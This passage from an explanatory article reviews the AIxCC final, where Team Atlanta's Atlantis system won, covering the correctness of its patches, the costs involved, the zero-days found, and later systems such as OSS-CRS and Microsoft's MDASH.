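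These results leave open whether patching without a PoV was a mistake. Theori's wrong patches came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The totals also combine patches with and without a PoV, so it is unclear how many correct patches Theori gained by patching without one.

### Patches that pass the checks and are still wrong

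A PoV and a set of tests cover only some of the ways people use a program. Researchers therefore call a patch that passes them "plausible", and the organisers examined the patches by hand before awarding points.

Zhang and colleagues describe a faulty patch for Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that handles compressed archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, and an attacker can make one point outside the folder where the user is extracting the files. A correct patch checks where each link leads and leaves the link unchanged. The faulty patch also rewrote relative links, such as "the file next to this one", as full paths on that computer. It stopped the attack and passed the tests, but if the user later moved the folder, the rewritten links would still point to the old location.

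To see how common such errors are, Zhang and colleagues gave two agents the organisers' PoVs for the final's 63 known vulnerabilities. The agents were MultiRetrieval, running by itself, and the August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the final. Each agent had three runs per vulnerability, with up to three patches per run, and two experts reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks.

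MultiRetrieval produced passing patches for 57 vulnerabilities, but 26 of the patches (46%) were wrong. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53, of which 20 (38%) were wrong. In the final, by contrast, 83.8% of Atlantis's counted patches were correct.

This is not a controlled comparison. The two agents attempted every vulnerability, including those that no finalist had triggered, while Atlantis worked only on vulnerabilities for which it had found a PoV. Atlantis also had to handle many vulnerabilities at once, in at most 30 minutes each. Building Wireshark took most of that time, and Atlantis failed to patch one Wireshark vulnerability that MultiRetrieval could fix in the laboratory.

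The team's own review, reported in *PatchIsland*, was less favourable. It found that 42 of Atlantis's patches in the final passed the automatic checks and that 11 of those (26%) were wrong. Zhang and colleagues' figure leaves out duplicate submissions, which may explain part of the difference.

The review also found that 27 of 28 patches for planted vulnerabilities were correct, but only 4 of 14 for flaws the organisers had not intended. The team attributes the difference to the organisers having written tests for the planted flaws but none for the others. One incorrect patch made a Java program return an empty result whenever its JSON reader failed, without fixing the fault in the reader. Unintended flaws are closer to what Atlantis would encounter in ordinary use, so the lower success rate is probably a better guide to its performance there.

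One of the four correct patches fixed a zero-day in PDFBox. The bug let a PDF whose pages referred to one another in a circle cause endless recursion. The project's developers adopted the same change, apart from one blank line. Someone suggested the change to them after Atlantis generated its patch, but the team does not know whether the suggestion came from Atlantis.

### Do newer agents still benefit from being combined?

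*PatchIsland* also compares Atlantis's full patching component with those of two rivals on the 92 planted vulnerabilities. Atlantis produced plausible patches for 84, Trail of Bits' Buttercup for 57 and Theori's RoboDuck for 16. Some of these patches may be wrong. The team also had to separate its rivals' patching components from the larger systems they were designed for, which may have made them less reliable.

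Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) provides better evidence on newer agents, because team members reviewed the patches by hand. They tested ten combinations of four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) and five models, using the versions available in February 2026. They ran each combination once on the same 63 vulnerabilities, with up to three attempts at each.

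The best combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the 2025 test. About 20% of the passing patches from the best combinations were wrong, as were about 40% of those from the weakest. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of coding agent.

Across the ten combinations, the reviewers found 145 wrong patches. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour, which 55 of them did. Another 38 stopped the crash without removing its cause. For a flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents limited the remote lookups that an attacker could request, when the correct fix was to turn them off.

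The team then tested whether combining agents would help. It gave Copilot, running GPT-5.3 Codex, groups of three to ten patches for the same vulnerability, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and asked it to choose the best. On vulnerabilities where at least one patch was wrong, this selection beat every individual agent at almost every group size and tied with the best agent at seven and eight patches.

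Combining newer agents therefore still helps, although the size of the gain is uncertain because each combination was run only once. The gain in the 2026 test came from comparing finished patches to see which was more likely to be correct. Atlantis never did this in the final, where it relied on its other agents mainly when the first had failed. Team Atlanta found three patches to be the best practical number, since more added cost without reliably improving the choice.

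## Why Atlantis came first, and what followed

Atlantis won the final by a wide margin, scoring nearly 80% more than the runner-up. It also spent far more than its closest rivals:

| Team | Score | Vulnerabilities found | Money spent | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $103,300 | 3.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $39,600 | 5.5 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $31,800 | 6.6 |

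Kim and colleagues report vulnerability counts as shares of 70, the number of planted vulnerabilities that DARPA first announced. The 43 they credit to Atlantis are 61% of that total, or 68% of the corrected total of 63, which Zhang and colleagues also use. Both percentages are uncertain because some of the 43 may not have been planted. Zhang and colleagues count exactly 43 correct PoVs for Atlantis, and a PoV for a zero-day could also earn points.

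### Where the lead came from

Finding flaws accounts for a small part of Atlantis's lead. Atlantis beat Trail of Bits by 27 points on PoVs and 5 on static-analysis reports, but by 70 on patches and 71 on bundles. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 41 vulnerabilities, two fewer than Atlantis, but finished with 105 points because it lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission code.

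Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability. Atlantis kept scoring in all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits levelled off after the third phase and Theori after the fourth. Lacrosse dropped out even earlier. Its scheduling machine ran out of memory, and the system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability and little else.

The most likely cause of the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori is a Wireshark challenge in the third phase. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, each about 20.9 GB when compiled, so a single build took up roughly 1 TB of disk space and could crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. Theori's logs also show LLM activity on first-phase challenges during the third phase, which suggests that its system had not cleaned up after finished work. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the teams chose which logs to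 send to the organisers.

Stopping early meant missing many of the easier points, which came in the later phases. Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev had 21 planted vulnerabilities between them, a third of the total, and most were easy to trigger.

Team Atlanta had prepared for a long run after encountering LLM usage limits, exhausted quotas and unexplained outages in the exhibition rounds. For the final, the organisers negotiated limits with Anthropic that were more than four times the standard ones. The team then capped each component's LLM use per minute so that heavy use by a bug-finding component could not delay the patching agents.

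Atlantis still had serious faults. It missed all the Apache POI challenges. Its logs from those challenges contain only the regular signals meant to show the organisers that it was running, so anyone watching those signals would have thought it was healthy.

Another fault could have been much worse. To keep Atlantis from patching harnesses, the team had made it skip files with "fuzz" in their path. In a last test hours before the deadline, members noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in project names, such as "r3-ossfuzz-sqlite3". With names like that, Atlantis would have treated every file as a harness and written no patches. It would have kept its 79.6 points for PoVs and little more, probably enough only for sixth place. Team Atlanta learned afterwards that no project in the final had such a name, so the fault would not have mattered.

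Accuracy decided second place but not first. Without its penalty for wrong submissions, Theori would have had 227 points, more than Trail of Bits but still 166 fewer than Atlantis. DARPA credited the winning team with the highest rate of accurate submissions, but in Kim and colleagues' own table Shellphish's rate is higher, at 94.8% compared with 91.3% for Atlantis.

The difficulty of the challenges also favoured reliable systems. Zhang and colleagues judge that a system that applied standard techniques reliably throughout would have reached the top three. They base this on laboratory tests in which plain fuzzing found about half of the known vulnerabilities and each of two patching agents correctly fixed about half.

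That judgement probably overrates the standard techniques slightly. In the lab tests, the fuzzer ran only on harnesses that could reach a known flaw, whereas the finalists had 301 harnesses and did not know which ones mattered. The patching agents also started from the organisers' PoVs, including some for flaws that the fuzzer had never triggered. Outages also helped make the top three easier to reach, since Theori finished third even though it stopped scoring partway through.

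The scores are therefore good evidence that Atlantis was the most dependable system and the best at turning a crash into a complete, correct answer, but weaker evidence that it had better techniques for finding flaws than its rivals. Theori earned more points than Atlantis for Java PoVs, 31.6 against 27.0, even though Theori's system stalled. Atlantis's failure on POI probably contributed to that difference, but no one can tell from the available logs how much came from that failure and how much from the systems' techniques.

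### What it cost

Atlantis spent about $2,400 for each vulnerability it found, compared with about $1,400 for Trail of Bits and about $940 for Theori. About 72% of Atlantis's spending went to Azure, as expected for a system that ran several fuzzers on thousands of processor cores.

Atlantis was the least cost-efficient of the three, but unspent money had no value in the competition, and the team had set out to use as much of its budget as possible. Atlantis spent $63,700 more than Trail of Bits and scored 173 more points, or 2.7 points per additional $1,000. It is unclear whether the other two teams could have scored more points at their earlier rates by spending more, because their systems stalled before they could try.

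Atlantis spent $29,400 on 4.1 billion LLM tokens, while Trail of Bits spent $21,100 on 12.8 billion. Atlantis's tokens cost more because it relied on more powerful models and asked them for longer answers. Ranking the seven teams by LLM spending gives the final ranking, except that Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain are swapped. This does not show that spending on LLMs won points, because a system that crashes stops both scoring and using LLMs.

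DARPA gave a much lower figure, an average of about $152 per "competition task", but did not define a task. It compared this figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Zhang and colleagues list spending for the seven teams that adds up to about $355,500, slightly less than the total in DARPA's award-ceremony slides. The $355,500 would pay for about 2,340 tasks at $152 each, but seven teams working on 53 challenges make only 371 attempts, at an average of about $960. If DARPA used a similar spending total, a task must be much smaller than one team's attempt at one challenge, and is certainly not a vulnerability found and fixed.

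Even the higher figures leave out most of the cost, because they cover computing and LLM use during the final but not two years of salaries or the credits the teams used in development.

### Zero-days

Planted flaws made scoring possible, but finding zero-days is closer to the work the systems were meant to do. DARPA announced that the seven teams found 18 zero-days in the final, 6 in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and supplied 11 patches. The maintainers of one C project independently found and fixed one of these bugs during the competition.

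Team Atlanta credits Atlantis with six of the 18 zero-days, three in each language. Atlantis may have found fewer than six in the final, since the team's description includes the SQLite3 bug from the 2024 semifinal, and SQLite3 was not among the final's projects. The technical report describes four zero-days in detail, three of them in SQLite3, so those three probably came from the semifinal or the rehearsals.

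Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct zero-days in 10 projects, 12 of them with a patch. They do not explain why their total is higher than DARPA's. The organisers may have identified more after August 2025, as they continued to work through the findings and report them privately to maintainers. In both counts, every finalist found at least one, including Lacrosse, which otherwise barely scored.

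### Making Atlantis usable

Four of the seven finalists published their systems on the day of the result, and the others did so later. DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million to teams that integrated their technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

Atlantis was still hard to run after its code was published. According to *OSS-CRS*, it needed more than 20 virtual machines on Azure and 42 TiB of cloud storage, and it called Azure's own software to add machines as it worked. The organisers had shut down the cloud environment the team wrote it for. Four other finalists released a version or instructions for running their systems locally, but Team Atlanta did neither for the original Atlantis.

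The team instead built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. It accepts any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, which more than 1,000 open-source projects use. The user writes one configuration file and runs three commands to set up the chosen systems, compile the project and start the search. Each system gets fixed processor cores, a memory limit and an LLM budget in dollars. Systems from different teams can work together through a shared folder, where one might save a PoV that another uses to patch the bug.

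Moving Atlantis's three finders to this framework took about three working days for Atlantis-Multilang, more than four for Atlantis-C and one for Atlantis-Java. The team left out some parts, including the concolic engines and Atlantis-C's backup fuzzers. For patching, it added a new LLM agent instead of moving the original component.

In the first published test, the team ran the finders on eight projects for up to 24 hours each. The finders shared one 32-core machine, and each project had an LLM budget of $50. They found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, at an LLM cost of at most $40 per bug. By March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed one, but had not yet responded to the other six reports.

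Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported lower numbers when they presented the work at a conference in August. Their abstract gives 7 bugs in 6 projects, only one of high severity. It does not explain the decrease, but maintainers may have rejected some of the reports that were still pending in March. By August, the framework had grown to include components from all seven finalists.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, reports a larger total. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) credits Team Atlanta's use of OSS-CRS with finding 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and the data-caching system memcached, but does not say how many the maintainers had confirmed.

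OpenSSF accepted OSS-CRS as a "sandbox" project, its entry level, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026). OpenSSF staff plan to help check reports and patches before they reach maintainers, and there is good reason to do so. The curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, criticised Google for sending valid bug reports without patches.

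### From Atlantis to MDASH

At Microsoft, Kim and the colleagues who moved with him built a new system codenamed MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, published in May 2026, describes more than 100 specialised agents that work in five stages. The system first indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker might get in. "Auditor" agents then look for possible flaws, and "debater" agents argue over whether each one is real and reachable. After MDASH merges duplicates, a last group of agents tries to write an input that triggers each flaw.

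MDASH keeps several ideas from Atlantis. It combines different models and agents, removes duplicates before the resource-intensive steps, and tries to prove a flaw by making the program fail. The biggest difference is that its five stages start with LLMs reading the code and include no separate fuzzing stage, whereas Atlantis relied heavily on ordinary fuzzing. MDASH can also report a flaw without a PoV if the type of flaw does not allow one, though AIxCC would not have counted such a report as a discovery. Security researchers work alongside MDASH and can add their knowledge of a codebase through plugins, while Atlantis had to run on its own.

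One of the flaws it found in Windows shows the reasoning involved. A Windows service that sets up encrypted connections copied a record containing a memory address, but not the memory itself. Two parts of the program then held the same address, and each released the memory. An attacker could trigger this over the network with two packets and potentially take control of the machine. The relevant code was spread over six files, and the best clue was in one of them, where the programmers had handled the same kind of copy correctly.

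Microsoft credited MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical. When Microsoft ran it on a private test driver with 21 planted flaws, MDASH found them all with no false alarms. It also found 96% of 28 flaws in old versions of a Windows logging component, which Microsoft had confirmed over five years. Microsoft warns that this last result does not predict how many new flaws MDASH will find.

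The Linux kernel provides a test that Microsoft does not control, because the kernel's developers decide which fixes to accept. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes work with MDASH at Microsoft's FORGE Lab. Cen Zhang, who also led the study of the competition, gives totals for November 2026 of 59 bug reports, 33 CVEs (entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities) and 38 fixes merged into the kernel. The researchers also built eight working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. Atlantis had found nothing in the same kernel in the 2024 semifinal. That is a large change in two years, although the comparison is loose because Atlantis had only one day and no human help.

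MDASH also has to avoid adding to the flood of poor reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of MDASH's raw findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects.

### The system or the model

Microsoft concludes from MDASH that the software around the models contributes more to the results than the models themselves. Its main evidence is CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities. MDASH reproduced 88.45% of them using commercially available models, about five points more than the next system on the leaderboard. But systems on the leaderboard can use different models, so the lead could come partly from the choice of models. CyberGym also supplies a description of each flaw along with the code, so it tests the ability to trigger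 known flaws more than the ability to discover new ones.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion in December 2026, reporting that the simplest methods worked best for finding logic bugs. In a logic bug, the code runs as written but permits something it should not, such as letting one user read another's files.

Each company has a commercial interest in its answer, since Microsoft offers MDASH to customers and Anthropic sells access to models. The two findings may also both be right, because they concern different kinds of flaw. Most of Microsoft's Windows examples are memory errors, where an elaborate system can test its findings by using a sanitizer to confirm a crash. Logic bugs often cause no crash, so much of such a system is less useful for them.

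The evidence from AIxCC and later tests is also mixed on whether the model or the system around it matters more. In the final, the system mattered a great deal, because all seven teams had access to models of similar quality and several systems broke down. In Team Atlanta's 2026 patching tests, which didn't require six days of unattended operation, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of coding agent.

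Models have also improved a great deal since the final, when Atlantis used models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. In the same patching tests, the best agents of February 2026 did clearly better than Claude Code had with an older model. Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was less certain how much better it was at finding them.

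Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems than those of 2025. They still see a need for fuzzers, sanitizers and other traditional tools, because LLMs continue to report flaws that do not exist and to give different answers on different runs.
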